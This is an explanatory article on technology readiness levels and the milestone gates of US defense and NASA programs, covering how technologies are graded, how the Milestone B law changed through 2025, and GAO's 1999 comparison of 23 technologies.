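# Technology readiness levels and milestone gates in defense and space programs

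## The nine readiness levels and how a technology is graded

A technology readiness level, or TRL, is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. The scale runs from TRL 1, where scientists have observed and reported a basic principle, to TRL 9, where the finished system has worked on real missions. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale to plan its space technology. The US Department of Defense later adopted it for weapon programs, where officials check the grades before they let a program enter its next phase and spend the money for it. According to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, firms in aerospace, oil and gas, electronics and heavy equipment now assess their technology the same way.

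Engineers and managers needed the scale because "it works" means different things to different people. A chemist with a good result from one sample in an oven and a mission manager who has to bolt a part to a spacecraft may both call a material proven, but only the manager stands to lose a spacecraft if they are wrong. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper from NASA's Advanced Concepts Office, described the levels as a measurement system for judging how mature one technology is and for comparing maturity consistently across different types of technology. Twenty-five years later, GAO still found that scientists, program managers and systems engineers each judged readiness from their own perspective, with variable results.

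### From seven levels to nine

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version of the scale in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, it had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989, and NASA moved to nine levels during the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) gives a different chronology, in which NASA introduced the seven levels in the 1980s and a 1995 white paper raised the number to nine.

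The starting date is disputed because both a researcher's 1974 scheme and an official 1989 definition can count as the beginning. Levels 8 and 9 are harder to date. Mankins wrote that NASA had used the approach "on-and-off" in its technology planning for many years and had recently written it into NMI 7100, a management instruction on integrated technology planning. He then set out nine levels without marking any of them as new. He seems to have been recording existing practice rather than extending it, so the top two levels may be somewhat older than his paper. All nine had been written down by April 6, 1995, and the definitions have changed little since.

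The table below combines Mankins's definitions of the levels with the list in GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), an audit whose wording fits aircraft and vehicles as well as spacecraft. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of a technology's parts that engineers build to see whether the parts work together.

| TRL | Short description | What engineers must show | Example from Mankins |
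|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Scientific observations, or paper studies of basic properties | Tensile strength of a new fiber at different temperatures |
| 2 | Application formulated | A practical use for the principle, still speculative and without experimental proof | Thin-film devices that exploit a high-temperature superconductor |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Analysis, plus laboratory tests of the separate elements on which the idea depends | Reaching, in a laboratory, the temperature and pressure that a slush-hydrogen propellant needs |
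| 4 | Breadboard in a laboratory | The basic components working together, in improvised hardware | A fuzzy-logic method for avionics, running on a half-computer, half-bench rig with simulated vehicle inputs |
| 5 | Breadboard in a relevant environment | A much more faithful assembly with realistic supporting parts, in simulated conditions | A solar array blanket of a new material, in a thermal vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
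| 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | A representative model or prototype, well beyond the breadboard | A small-scale liquid-droplet radiator flying on a Space Shuttle pallet |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | A prototype near or at the planned system, in the conditions of real use | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | Actual system, complete and qualified | The final form, passing its tests under the expected conditions | A new control algorithm, tested in the Hubble telescope's computer in orbit |
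| 9 | Actual system, proven in missions | Successful operation under mission conditions, with the last bugs fixed | An artificial intelligence tool at work in NASA's mission control |

As a technology moves up the levels, the test article more closely resembles the final product, more of the surrounding parts are present, and the test conditions become more realistic.

Costs also rise, and Mankins gave a rough estimate for each level. TRL 1 and TRL 2 cost a technology program almost nothing, because scientific research budgets cover them. TRL 4 probably takes several times the investment of TRL 3, and TRL 5 several times that of TRL 4. TRL 8 is typically the most expensive, and TRL 7 costs a significant fraction of that amount. Moving through the levels can also take years. Chevrons, the saw-tooth edges that reduce the noise of some jet engines, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft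 in about seven years, a pace one NASA manager considered "almost meteoric".

Mankins expected some technologies to skip TRL 6 and TRL 7, because he thought demonstrations at those levels served more to give managers confidence than to meet research needs. He considered a TRL 7 demonstration normally worthwhile only when the mission depended on the technology and the risk was relatively high, and he noted that NASA had not always carried one out. By definition, every technology used in a real system passes through TRL 8 and TRL 9.

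A grade also applies only to a particular design in a particular use. The Space Shuttle's fuel cells, which combined hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity, were at TRL 9. If an engineer proposed a major improvement, NASA would put the new idea at TRL 1 and leave the old design at TRL 9. Under Mankins's slightly looser rule, an upgrade doesn't inherit TRL 9 either, but starts again "at the appropriate level". His rule seems more sensible, since a new engine may reuse much that engineers have already proven.

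### One radio, from circuit to cockpit

The 1999 audit illustrates the levels with a hypothetical new communications radio for an aircraft.

An idea for a new radio reaches TRL 3 once engineers have backed it with analysis and tested some of its elements, such as a circuit. They then build all the basic elements by hand and test them together, which GAO counts as TRL 5. The result may function like a radio but does not look like one, because its parts are hand-wired together on a sheet of plywood. The radio reaches TRL 6 when the engineers build a generic model, well beyond the plywood version, and demonstrate it in a laboratory. At this point, they have not yet tailored it to a specific aircraft.

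For TRL 7, the engineers put the components into a case that resembles the final design and demonstrate the radio aboard a surrogate, an aircraft that stands in for the intended one. For TRL 8, they install the radio in its final form in the cockpit of the intended aircraft and test it with the other equipment it must interface with. The radio reaches TRL 9 after operating successfully through several test missions. Problems can turn up at any of these steps, and fixing them delays the next one.

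The example skips TRL 4, which makes it a little generous. Under the definitions in the same audit's appendix, improvised hardware on a laboratory bench is at TRL 4, while TRL 5 requires a more faithful assembly and a simulated environment. A strict grader would probably put the plywood radio at 4. Raters sometimes disagree about real hardware too, which is unsurprising if the auditors' own illustration can be off by a level.

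### Relevant and operational environments

Most later arguments about readiness concern the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7. The two levels differ chiefly in where the technology is tested, with TRL 6 requiring a relevant environment and TRL 7 an operational one. An operational environment has the conditions of real use, such as flight for an aircraft, rough ground for a vehicle, or orbit for a satellite. A relevant environment needs to reproduce only the conditions that put the technology's success at risk, which GAO advises assessors to identify separately for each technology.

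Engineers can test Mankins's example of a solar array without a launch, because a thermal vacuum chamber with a solar simulator reproduces the vacuum, heat, cold and sunlight that matter to a solar cell. In his example of a droplet radiator, which sheds heat through liquid droplets, performance depends on microgravity, vacuum and temperature acting together. No chamber on the ground can combine them, so space is the relevant environment and engineers must fly the model even to reach TRL 6.

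The weak point of a TRL 6 test is that someone has to decide beforehand which stresses matter. If they leave out the one that later breaks the device, the technology can meet the criteria for TRL 6 and still fail at TRL 7. An operational test gives some protection because the real environment contains stresses that nobody thought of.

The article under test also changes between TRL 6 and TRL 7. At TRL 6 a representative model is enough, and the application demonstrated may be only similar to the planned one. At TRL 7 Mankins wanted a prototype of the planned application itself, at or near full scale. For the radio, engineers go from testing a generic set on a bench to flying one close to the final unit. Both the hardware and the test setting change in a single level, which is partly why the GAO list calls TRL 7 "a major step up".

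Developers can test a radio in a surrogate aircraft for the cost of some flight hours, but they can test a satellite sensor in its operational environment only by putting it in orbit. The 1999 audit noted that programs therefore make an exception for space technologies, generally accepting them once developers have built a prototype and tested it on the ground. GAO described this as TRL 6, the highest level a technology can reach without operating in space.

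The exception is reasonable on grounds of cost and access, but a satellite technology that counts as mature at TRL 6 has less evidence behind it than an aircraft technology that counts as mature at TRL 7. The exception also fits badly with Mankins's definition for technologies like the droplet radiator, where a ground test would not earn TRL 6.

Grading is also harder because, as GAO warns, organizations often define "simulated environment", "relevant environment" and "operational environment" differently. GAO prefers that a technology reach at least TRL 6, and ideally TRL 7, before a program starts to develop a product around it.

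### How a technology readiness assessment works

A technology readiness assessment is the formal procedure that identifies a program's critical technologies and grades each one. The Pentagon's instructions include the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), and MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) links to a February 2025 edition. GAO's 2020 guide, written for the whole federal government, divides the assessment into five steps: plan it and pick the team, identify the critical technologies, evaluate them, write the report, and use the findings.

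The program manager or the technology's developer drafts the assessment plan. It states which level definitions the team will use and what will count as proof, including whether assessors must watch the tests themselves or can rely on written records, and how many tests each grade requires. It also sets out how to handle disagreements among the experts. The team reviews the draft before any grading starts. GAO also wants a realistic timetable, with a smaller scope if there are too few people to do the work by a fixed date.

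The Department of Defense has changed who grades a technology. Under its *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), an independent review team of subject matter experts did the grading. Under its *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* (2011), the program manager sends the assessment plan to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who later reviews the final report and gives an independent assessment to the official in charge of the decision.

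GAO recommends a team of three to five experts with experience in judging technology maturity. For a formal assessment, they should come from outside the program; they might work at government laboratories or universities, or be retired. Program staff may observe. If the field is so small that no outsiders are available, a separate board can review the team's work. The program manager usually recruits the team, despite having an obvious interest in the result.

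The next step is choosing the critical technologies, which may matter more than the grading. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and if the system needs it to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. A thirty-year-old engine can be critical if it has to run in conditions where it has never run before, but a new coating is not critical if any coating would do.

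The team identifies candidate critical technologies by going through a work breakdown structure, a document that divides the system into its parts, and asking questions about each part. The team should define each critical technology at a level where engineers can test it, and include any software it needs to function. GAO also asks the team to record why it left technologies off the list.

An overly long list of critical technologies takes money and attention away from those that need the most work, but leaving a critical technology off the list does more damage because it then gets no grade at all. Familiarity with a technology is a common cause of such omissions. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the technology for Crusader, a new artillery system, and had failed to identify all the critical technologies. The Defense Department attributed this partly to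 the Army's long experience with some of them.

Auditors concluded that the Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia class, twelve submarines projected to cost $126 billion, similarly did not list several technologies as critical. They also concluded that Congress may not have known the full risk as it committed more money.

The evidence has to come from documents that the team can check, such as test reports, analyses, requirements and schematics. The assessors confirm that the test article and test environment were acceptable for the level claimed, and that the results were sufficient. They then assign one level to each critical technology rather than a single grade to the program. The managers check the report for factual errors and add a written response, including any disagreement with the grades. The report should reach the deciding officials before their review.

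Experts told GAO that a readiness rating stays current for one to six months, depending on the type of technology and how fast it evolves.

When a technology falls short of its target level, the program can switch to a more mature alternative, persuade the users to accept a less demanding requirement, or keep developing the technology. If it keeps developing the technology, it needs a technology maturation plan, which lists the activities that will bring the technology from its present level up to the target. Later assessments measure progress against the plan, and the program updates it.

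A manager can run the whole procedure on a smaller scale for their own information. The Navy did this for the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, a radar-jamming pod for its EA-18G Growler aircraft. In October 2018 it hired two contractors to demonstrate existing technology. Each had to supply prototypes and show them working in a relevant environment. Each also divided its design into technical elements and assessed the design's maturity.

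In July 2019 an independent Navy team reviewed those self-assessments and supplementary information from the contractors, made its own assessments, and found the technology available for the job. Partly on that basis, the program proposed to proceed as a middle tier acquisition, a faster defense route that aims to prototype or field a system within five years. Only the judgment was independent, since the evidence came from the two companies. This is normal because assessment teams typically work from documents that the program supplies.

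### What a level does not measure

A TRL describes what engineers have already shown. According to GAO, an assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or judge whether it will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. It can identify specific gaps, such as missing test data, but other analysts then have to work out how those gaps might affect the project.

A level also does not measure how hard the remaining steps will be. Of two technologies at TRL 5, one may be a few months from TRL 6 and the other a decade. The levels are only a ranking, so the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 6 to 7, and an average of several technologies' levels has no clear meaning.

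Engineers use separate tools to assess how hard it will be to advance a technology to a higher level. The Research and Development Degree of Difficulty, which Mankins published in 2002, is a five-point scale on which 5 means a very difficult path from the present level to the desired one. The Advancement Degree of Difficulty uses questions about design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations to list the necessary activities, their cost and duration, and the likelihood that they cannot be done. Not every agency uses a standard version of it, and some rely on the maturation plan for the same information.

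Technology readiness levels also don't directly measure how well a technology fits with the other parts of a system. The radio in GAO's example is not integrated with the rest of the cockpit until TRL 8, which is late to discover that it interferes with the navigation equipment. GAO's guide describes separate scales for grading the connections (integration readiness) and the system as a whole (system readiness). According to GAO, programs can miscount their interfaces when they identify too few critical technologies, and interfaces and integration are a significant cause of system failures.

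A technology can work perfectly and still be impossible to build in quantity at a tolerable price, so a separate scale of ten manufacturing readiness levels grades how ready it is for production. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, now treats technology readiness as one of five areas that decide whether a new technology gets into service. The other four are manufacturing, the commitment of buyers, a funded military requirement and the willingness of troops to adopt the technology. A software scale is due to follow.

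The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced another readiness scale, which rates how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. The department had never had a way to measure this.

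## Milestone reviews and the rules that tie them to readiness

Officials check readiness levels at reviews called milestone gates. The Department of Defense puts its largest weapon programs through three gates, Milestones A, B and C, and a program can't enter the next phase until the official in charge approves.

The full sequence applies to major defense acquisition programs, which the law defines mostly by cost. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a program qualifies if its expected spending exceeds $1 billion on research, development and testing, or $4.5 billion on procurement, in fiscal 2024 dollars. The Secretary of Defense can also designate a program that falls below those figures. GAO counted 75 major programs in 2026.

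### One missile through three milestones

Suppose the Army wants a missile that can find moving vehicles through smoke and rain. Every part already exists except the seeker, the sensor in the nose that picks out the target. A laboratory has a seeker working on a bench, at TRL 4.

The Army first compares the missile with other ways of doing the job, such as artillery or drones. At Milestone A, an official decides whether the missile is worth pursuing and, if so, allows the program to spend money on maturing its technology. The program office then hires companies to build and test prototype seekers, before anyone has committed to building the missile.

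The milestone decision authority is the official who decides whether a program passes a milestone review. For most major programs this is the acquisition executive of the military service that will own the weapon, and for some it is the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. Before Milestone A, the uniformed chief of the service advises this official on the trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance.

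Late in this phase, the engineers hold a preliminary design review, where they have to show that the outline design of the whole missile can meet its requirements. Next, approval at Milestone B moves the program into engineering and manufacturing development, where the contractor designs the complete missile, builds test missiles and fires them. According to the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, the aim is to verify that the system meets all its requirements before production.

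Milestone C is the decision to start production. The factory starts with small batches, troops test the missile in realistic conditions, and a further decision allows full-rate production. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* provisions require the official who approves Milestone C to send Congress a summary report within 15 days.

The department spends most of the money after Milestone C, because buying thousands of missiles usually costs more than designing one, but it commits that money at Milestone B. The Milestone B section of the U.S. Code requires the official to consider whether the program has set an estimated unit cost and a date for the first usable missiles, and whether the department can expect the funds for both development and production. Those estimates become the baseline against which Congress measures later overruns. The contractor also hires its workforce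 and signs up suppliers based on the Milestone B decision.

An official can still stop a program after Milestone B, but doing so saves less money. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for its GPS satellites before its acquisition executive recommended canceling it in late 2025. Industry experts told GAO in the 1990s that solving technology problems before product development saves ten times as much as correcting them afterward. That figure is an estimate, but it explains why debates about readiness so often focus on Milestone B.

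### NASA's key decision points

NASA calls the same kind of review a key decision point, but its letters don't match the Pentagon's. Key decision point A starts work on the concept and its technology, and B starts preliminary design. C follows the preliminary design review and allows final design and construction to begin. NASA also sets the project's cost and schedule baseline at C, so C serves roughly the same purpose as the Pentagon's Milestone B. An agency-wide official decides for the most expensive and riskiest projects, and the head of the responsible directorate, such as science, decides for the others.

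NASA expects a project to bring its critical technologies to TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, because that is when engineers fix how much weight, power and space each part of the spacecraft may use. An instrument whose size is still changing can force changes to all of those limits. The expectation comes from NASA policy rather than statute, so the agency can make exceptions.

Military satellite programs also once had a gate called Key Decision Point B, which came before preliminary design and triggered a formal review of whether the technology was mature. Congress removed the term from the law at the end of 2011, which left satellites under the same Milestone B rule as tanks and aircraft.

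### From an audit to a statute

The Pentagon's gates were not originally tied to the readiness scale. In July 1999, when NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory were already using the scale, GAO recommended that the whole department adopt it or something similar. It also recommended that a technology reach a level comparable to TRL 7 before the department committed to developing and producing a weapon that needed it. The department "generally agreed" with the report and its recommendations.

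The Defense Department adopted the scale but did not require TRL 7. In 2001 a senior Pentagon science official endorsed readiness levels for new major programs, and in 2003 the department issued its first deskbook on how to assess them. The department's acquisition instruction of the same year required a demonstration in a relevant environment (TRL 6) and described an operational environment (TRL 7) as preferable. A later revision, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described as the first major change in over five years, added independent reviews of technology maturity before final development. It also called for competing prototypes in the earlier phase, so two or more companies would have to build something before the department picked a design.

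In January 2006 Congress wrote the requirement into law, barring any major program from passing Milestone B until the milestone decision authority certified, among other things, that the technology had been "demonstrated in a relevant environment". The definition of TRL 6 uses the same phrase, so the law in effect made TRL 6 the minimum without mentioning the scale. Congress has rewritten the section many times since. The table shows the changes that affected technology or the surrounding rules.

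| Date | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| January 2006 | Created the certification, with a waiver for national security |
| May 2009 | Required an independent review by the Pentagon's research director; added yearly reviews and budget notices for programs with a waiver |
| December 2011 | Removed the separate gate for military space programs |
| December 2016 | Replaced the research office's review with an independent technical risk assessment |
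| December 2024 | Turned the certification into a list of factors to consider; repealed the waiver |
| December 2025 | Removed one factor, on the work of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council |

The law was most demanding in the middle of this period. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) section, the official had to certify the technology and could not delegate the job. After the preliminary design review, the official also had to certify that the program had a high likelihood of accomplishing its mission. The section also required fourteen written determinations on subjects such as affordability, market research and the cost of maintenance.

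The official could waive any of these requirements, but only after finding that the department could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives. Within 30 days, the official had to send Congress the waiver and the reasons for it in writing, and then review the program at least once a year until it satisfied every requirement. Until then, each budget document about the program had to state prominently that the program did not meet all the requirements.

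So the main consequence of a waiver was publicity, which can deter a program that competes for money every year. But the law also let the official who needed the certification decide, based on the independent review, whether a test environment counted as relevant. For a borderline technology, a generous reading of "relevant" would have been easier than a waiver.

### TRL 6 or TRL 7

GAO has never accepted TRL 6 as the general standard. Its 2026 assessment treats a technology as mature for product development at TRL 7, with the usual exception for satellites. The hypothetical missile could therefore reach Milestone B with its seeker at TRL 6 and meet the law's technology requirement, yet be listed in GAO's next assessment as a program with immature technology.

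Part of the disagreement arises because GAO took its standard largely from successful commercial firms. GAO noted in 1999 that these firms launch a product after they have finished developing the technology, which is later than the Pentagon launches a program. It judged that a weapon program became comparable only at or after the start of engineering and manufacturing development. Even that comparison is loose, because a carmaker can test a new sensor on an existing car for a winter.

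The Army's problem is harder. To reach TRL 7, the seeker has to work in real operating conditions, in a form close to the final one, but the final missile doesn't exist yet because the Army hasn't paid anyone to design it in detail. An older missile or an aircraft could carry the seeker instead, at some expense. For a submarine hull or an engine that only fits a new airframe, though, the surrogate would be most of the weapon. A strict TRL 7 rule would then require the program to do much of its development before it had permission to start.

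The argument for requiring TRL 7 is that it exposes problems earlier. If the requirement is only TRL 6, the step to TRL 7, which changes both the hardware and the test setting, comes after the department has set its baseline. If the seeker then fails in real rain, the Army is already paying a full contractor workforce, and the rest of the missile has to wait or change around it.

The 1999 audit does not settle the matter for either side, because the programs that met their goals had started with key technologies anywhere from TRL 6 to TRL 8. The Air Force Research Laboratory's practice at the time is a bigger problem for defenders of the law. The laboratory considered TRL 6 an acceptable risk for launching a program and TRL 7 an acceptable risk for entering engineering and manufacturing development. In 2006 Congress set the level for the later decision at TRL 6, which the laboratory had considered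 adequate only for launching a program.

TRL 7 seems the better standard wherever a surrogate is cheap, as it is for many sensors, radios and computers. It is a poor standard where engineers would have to build the weapon to run the test. A statute that sets a single level can't account for that difference, and officials who follow the lower level haven't necessarily been careless.

### What a program can do when a technology falls short

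If the seeker is still at TRL 5 when Milestone B approaches, the Army has several ways out, and each of them disappoints someone.

A developer can wait for a technology to mature before building a product that depends on it. Hughes, a satellite maker, put off developing its HS-702 satellite until the solar cells it needed had matured, which took more than ten years. A company can do this if its older products keep selling. An Army missile program that waits has to explain to Congress why it isn't spending its money, and the troops who asked for the new missile keep using the old one.

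If the users agree, the Army can lower the requirement, perhaps by accepting a missile that works in rain but not in smoke. Using an older seeker from another missile usually also means lowering the requirement, since the Army only wanted a new seeker because the old ones fell short. The Navy made this kind of choice on the Virginia class submarine, keeping an existing weapon ejection system after the replacement failed to mature. The Comanche helicopter program had inflexible performance requirements, so it had to take advanced sensors and avionics that were not ready.

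Another route is to field the missile with the older seeker while a separate team keeps developing the new one for a later version. GAO now favors this approach, which it found at leading companies. These companies start with a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability to be worth having, and remove any technology that would delay it. This works best when engineers design the product with swappable parts, which they have to plan for before they know which part will be late.

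Finally, the Army can mature the seeker during development. This can make sense if an enemy has just fielded something that the old missile can't defeat, because working on the seeker and the rest of the missile at once may save years, provided the seeker works. The Army can reduce the risk by keeping a second seeker design in reserve and writing a realistic maturation plan. But most managers of the troubled programs that GAO studied in 1999 hadn't chosen this course after weighing the others. They had little choice but to accept the technologies and hope they would work.

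Someone also needs the authority to refuse a technology. At Ford, the team developing a new Jaguar rejected a night vision system because it cost too much, even though it was at TRL 8 and clearly ready. GAO recommended giving Pentagon program managers the same authority to refuse a technology that wasn't ready.

### Why programs go ahead anyway

A missile program manager who rejects an immature seeker needs another organization to finish developing it, and often no other organization has the money. The Pentagon's laboratories and other science and technology organizations have fairly fixed budgets, and the department typically does not fund them to take a technology past TRL 5, when they have shown that it is feasible. Weapon programs attract far larger budgets. GAO concluded in 1999 that, in practice, an immature technology often had to move into a weapon program to get funding.

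The law requires TRL 6 at Milestone B, but laboratory funding stops at TRL 5, so the weapon program itself must advance the technology by at least one level. The phase between Milestones A and B exists partly for this purpose. By the time the seeker reaches Milestone B, however, the missile has a program office, contractors and supporters in the Army, so refusing approval is bound to be harder than it would have been while the seeker was still in the laboratory.

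Other pressures work in the same direction. Users who worry about an enemy want the highest possible performance. Technologists see a new program as a chance to get their inventions into service. Programs also compete for funds, and a weapon with unique features does better than one built from proven parts. A program that promises a modest weapon on time may therefore lose funding.

A failed test is also easier to handle in the science organizations, where engineers treat it as normal and can spend another year on the problem. Inside a weapon program, the same failure threatens a schedule that Congress has already seen. GAO found that the more successful technologies in its 1999 sample had stayed with science and technology organizations until at least TRL 6, and often TRL 8 or higher.

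Everyone involved can act in good faith and do what seems reasonable to them, yet still bring the seeker to Milestone B too early. A gate can counter these incentives only if the official who makes the decision is willing to withhold approval, and that official usually works for the service that wants the weapon.

### The middle tier has no readiness minimum

The middle tier of acquisition, the five-year route that the Navy proposed for its jammer pod, lets a program avoid the gates altogether. Congress created it in 2015, and the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) sets out its two branches, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. A program on either branch skips the department's usual process for approving requirements. The law also excludes it from the definition of a major defense acquisition program, however much it costs, so the Milestone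 B statute doesn't apply to it.

The middle tier pathway is no longer only for small projects. The 23 middle tier programs in GAO's 2026 assessment, generally those that would exceed the cost threshold for a major program, plan to spend at least $49 billion in total. The department's policy does not clearly require these programs to start with mature technology, and it does not direct them to develop immature technology elsewhere. Nearly half of the middle tier programs GAO has reviewed since 2018 entered the pathway with technology at TRL 6 or lower.

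A defender of the policy could reply that engineers raise readiness by prototyping. A rapid prototyping program looks much like the phase between Milestones A and B, and nobody expects TRL 7 at the start of that phase. The comparison holds for programs that treat the five years as an experiment and then go through Milestone B. It fails for programs that expect to field what they build at the end, because they commit to delivering a system, as a development program does, without first passing Milestone B. This defense hardly applies to the rapid fielding branch, which goes straight to production.

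In July 2026 GAO recommended that the department require middle tier programs either to start with mature technology or to develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed.

### The rules in late 2026

Congress repealed the certification requirement at Milestone B in December 2024, almost a year before the Pentagon announced its larger acquisition reform. The section that required it is still in the law, now as section 4252 of title 10, but its heading has changed from "certification required" to "factors to be considered".

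The new wording oddly lists each factor as if it were a fact, including that the program's technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", but requires the official only to confirm having considered the list. The natural reading is that an official may consider the seeker's test record, find it inadequate, and approve the missile anyway. Congress removed the waiver because there is nothing left to waive, and also removed the ban on delegating the decision and the notices in budget documents.

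Some of the official's remaining duties are worded more strongly. Before approving Milestone B, the official must "ensure" that there is enough information about the program to justify entering development and that sound plans exist for moving to production. The program manager must report any change that undermines the basis of the decision, and the official may then rescind the approval. These duties are broad enough to cover an immature seeker, but they don't set a readiness level it must reach.

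Congress now receives less information by default. The 2016 text required a summary within 15 days of approval that identified the critical technologies engineers hadn't yet demonstrated in a relevant environment. Today the committees receive a written record, also within 15 days, stating that the official considered the factors. They can still request the explanation and the documents behind it, but a committee that doesn't suspect a problem may never see them.

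The U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* section, still in force in August 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve an independent assessment before Milestone B and again before production decisions. Each assessment must identify any critical technology or manufacturing process that engineers have not successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. The department must still find out whether a critical technology has reached TRL 6, but the law no longer forbids going ahead if it has not.

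The November 2025 reform changed the acquisition system around the milestone gate more than the gate itself. It followed an April executive order that emphasized speed and flexibility in buying weapons. On November 7, Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now also uses the name Department of War, announced a set of directives at the National War College. One memorandum, listed in the department's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, ordered the department to turn its acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System". Another began to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the services had used to justify their requirements.

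According to GAO's summary, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* makes technology readiness assessments an input to every program's risk management. It would also extend maturation plans and lists of critical technologies to the middle tier, to guide programs and support oversight. For rapid prototyping, however, it suggests that an assessment could look only at integration, meaning how well the parts work together.

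That last idea would fill a gap in the readiness scale, but it would also let a program skip checking whether each part works on its own. For the imaginary missile, an assessor might check that the seeker fits the nose and exchanges data with the guidance computer, but not whether it can see through smoke.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, described it as a shift to a portfolio-based model for buying major systems, in which managers would oversee groups of related weapons. The act changed the Milestone B statute only slightly. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* section, Congress struck the factor about the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers that reviews what the services ask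 for. Fourteen factors remain, and demonstration in a relevant environment is still the second.

The Pentagon has been slower to change its instructions. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, as of June 2026, lists a replacement for the old requirements process on January 15 and a change to the short overarching acquisition instruction on April 8. It lists no revision to the instruction that governs Milestones A, B and C since November 2021, and none to the middle tier instruction since November 2024. The rule that the department agreed with GAO to adopt for the middle tier was therefore still missing from its policy when GAO reported in July.

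Moshe Schwartz, an acquisition specialist at a procurement industry coalition, doubts that much of the reform is new. In *Department of War Acquisition Reform* (2026), he points out that the Pentagon had already tried several of the reform's ideas, including portfolio management and better cost estimates, and that others were existing policy. Portfolio management could still help with readiness if it lets an executive move money from a weapon with a late technology to one that is ready, since the executive would then lose less by refusing to approve the late one. On July 27, 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced that it had redesignated its acquisition executives to run portfolios. GAO found that same month that the Pentagon was still managing its investments one program at a time.

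## The 1999 audit that compared 23 technologies

Between March 1998 and June 1999, GAO auditors compared 23 technologies to find out whether products were more likely to arrive on time and on budget if the technology was mature when engineers put it into the design. This comparison was the basis of GAO's case for requiring TRL 7 before development.

The auditors visited six companies: Ford, Hughes, 3M, Motorola, Harris Semiconductor and Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a maker of medical devices. GAO picked them because they had a reputation for developing advanced products faster than before. Only Ford and Hughes supplied technologies for the comparison. Ford supplied voice-activated controls, adaptive cruise control and a night vision system for drivers, and Hughes supplied a solar cell array.

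The other 19 technologies came from five weapon programs, some of which had run into trouble and some of which had not:

- The Comanche, an Army helicopter: its engine, rotor, infrared sensor, helmet-mounted display and integrated avionics.
- The Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT), an Army weapon meant to find tanks on its own: its acoustic sensor, infrared seeker, warhead, navigation unit and data processor.
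- The Navy's Virginia class attack submarine: a new kind of periscope and a system for launching weapons.
- The Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, which was to carry Marines from ship to shore: its fast hull, diesel engine, water jet, armor and navigation display.
- The Airborne Laser, an Air Force plan to shoot down ballistic missiles from a Boeing 747: its laser and the system that controls the beam.

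The auditors asked the managers of each technology to grade how ready it had been when it entered the product or program. For BAT, that meant looking back more than ten years. The grades ran from TRL 2 to TRL 9. GAO could then report what later happened to four products.

| Product | Grade of each technology at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine and rotor 5; infrared sensor, helmet display and avionics 3 | 101 percent | 120 percent |
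| BAT submunition | Acoustic sensor 2; seeker, warhead, navigation unit and processor 3 | 88 percent | 62 percent |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | Solar cells 6 | No growth | No delay |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | Voice-activated controls and adaptive cruise control, both 8 | No growth | No delay |

These four products account for 13 of the 23 technologies. Another nine belonged to the submarine, the amphibious vehicle and the laser, which had not been in product development long enough to have results. The last, Ford's night vision system, never went into a car. The study therefore has outcomes for only four products.

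### A sensor for tanks and a voice control for cars

BAT began in 1985 with a contractor's proposal for an unmanned weapon that could strike armored vehicles far behind enemy lines, locating them partly by the sound of their movement. Army leaders accepted the concept, drafted requirements and launched a program. The Army's science organizations, which might have asked how well the acoustic detection worked, had little or no part in the decision.

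At that point the acoustic sensor existed only in engineering studies, which is TRL 2. Engineers still had to cut the noise to an acceptable level, develop microphones with enough range, and shrink the sensor to fit the system that would deliver it. The Army did not build a prototype until more than six years after the program's launch, when the program was already in engineering and manufacturing development. The manager couldn't ease the requirement and use a proven technology, because the Army had no other way of doing the job. Technical problems therefore caused delays and higher costs, and program officials attributed at least part of BAT's overrun to the new technologies.

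BAT's navigation unit did have a proven alternative, one already in production for other systems. The contractor's original design used it, but after the program launched, the contractor substituted a newer unit. The program manager asked an Army research center to assess the newer unit, the center found it unready, and BAT eventually went back to existing technology.

Ford spent about ten years on voice-activated controls, which let a driver work the windows and radio by speaking, before assigning them to a particular car. By 1993 processors were fast enough and memory cheap enough, and customers wanted more features with less distraction. Ford set cost and performance requirements over the next year and never relaxed them. Engineers demonstrated the controls as a complete system that fit the car before the Jaguar's development program accepted them in September 1995. Ford officials told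 GAO that the product had met all its cost and schedule targets.

Neither technology matured quickly, but Ford did most of its waiting before it had a car program to delay, whereas the Army was already paying for a program office and a contractor. Ford could also sell a Jaguar without voice control if the technology never worked, but a BAT that couldn't find tanks was useless. The Army's problem was much harder to solve, too.

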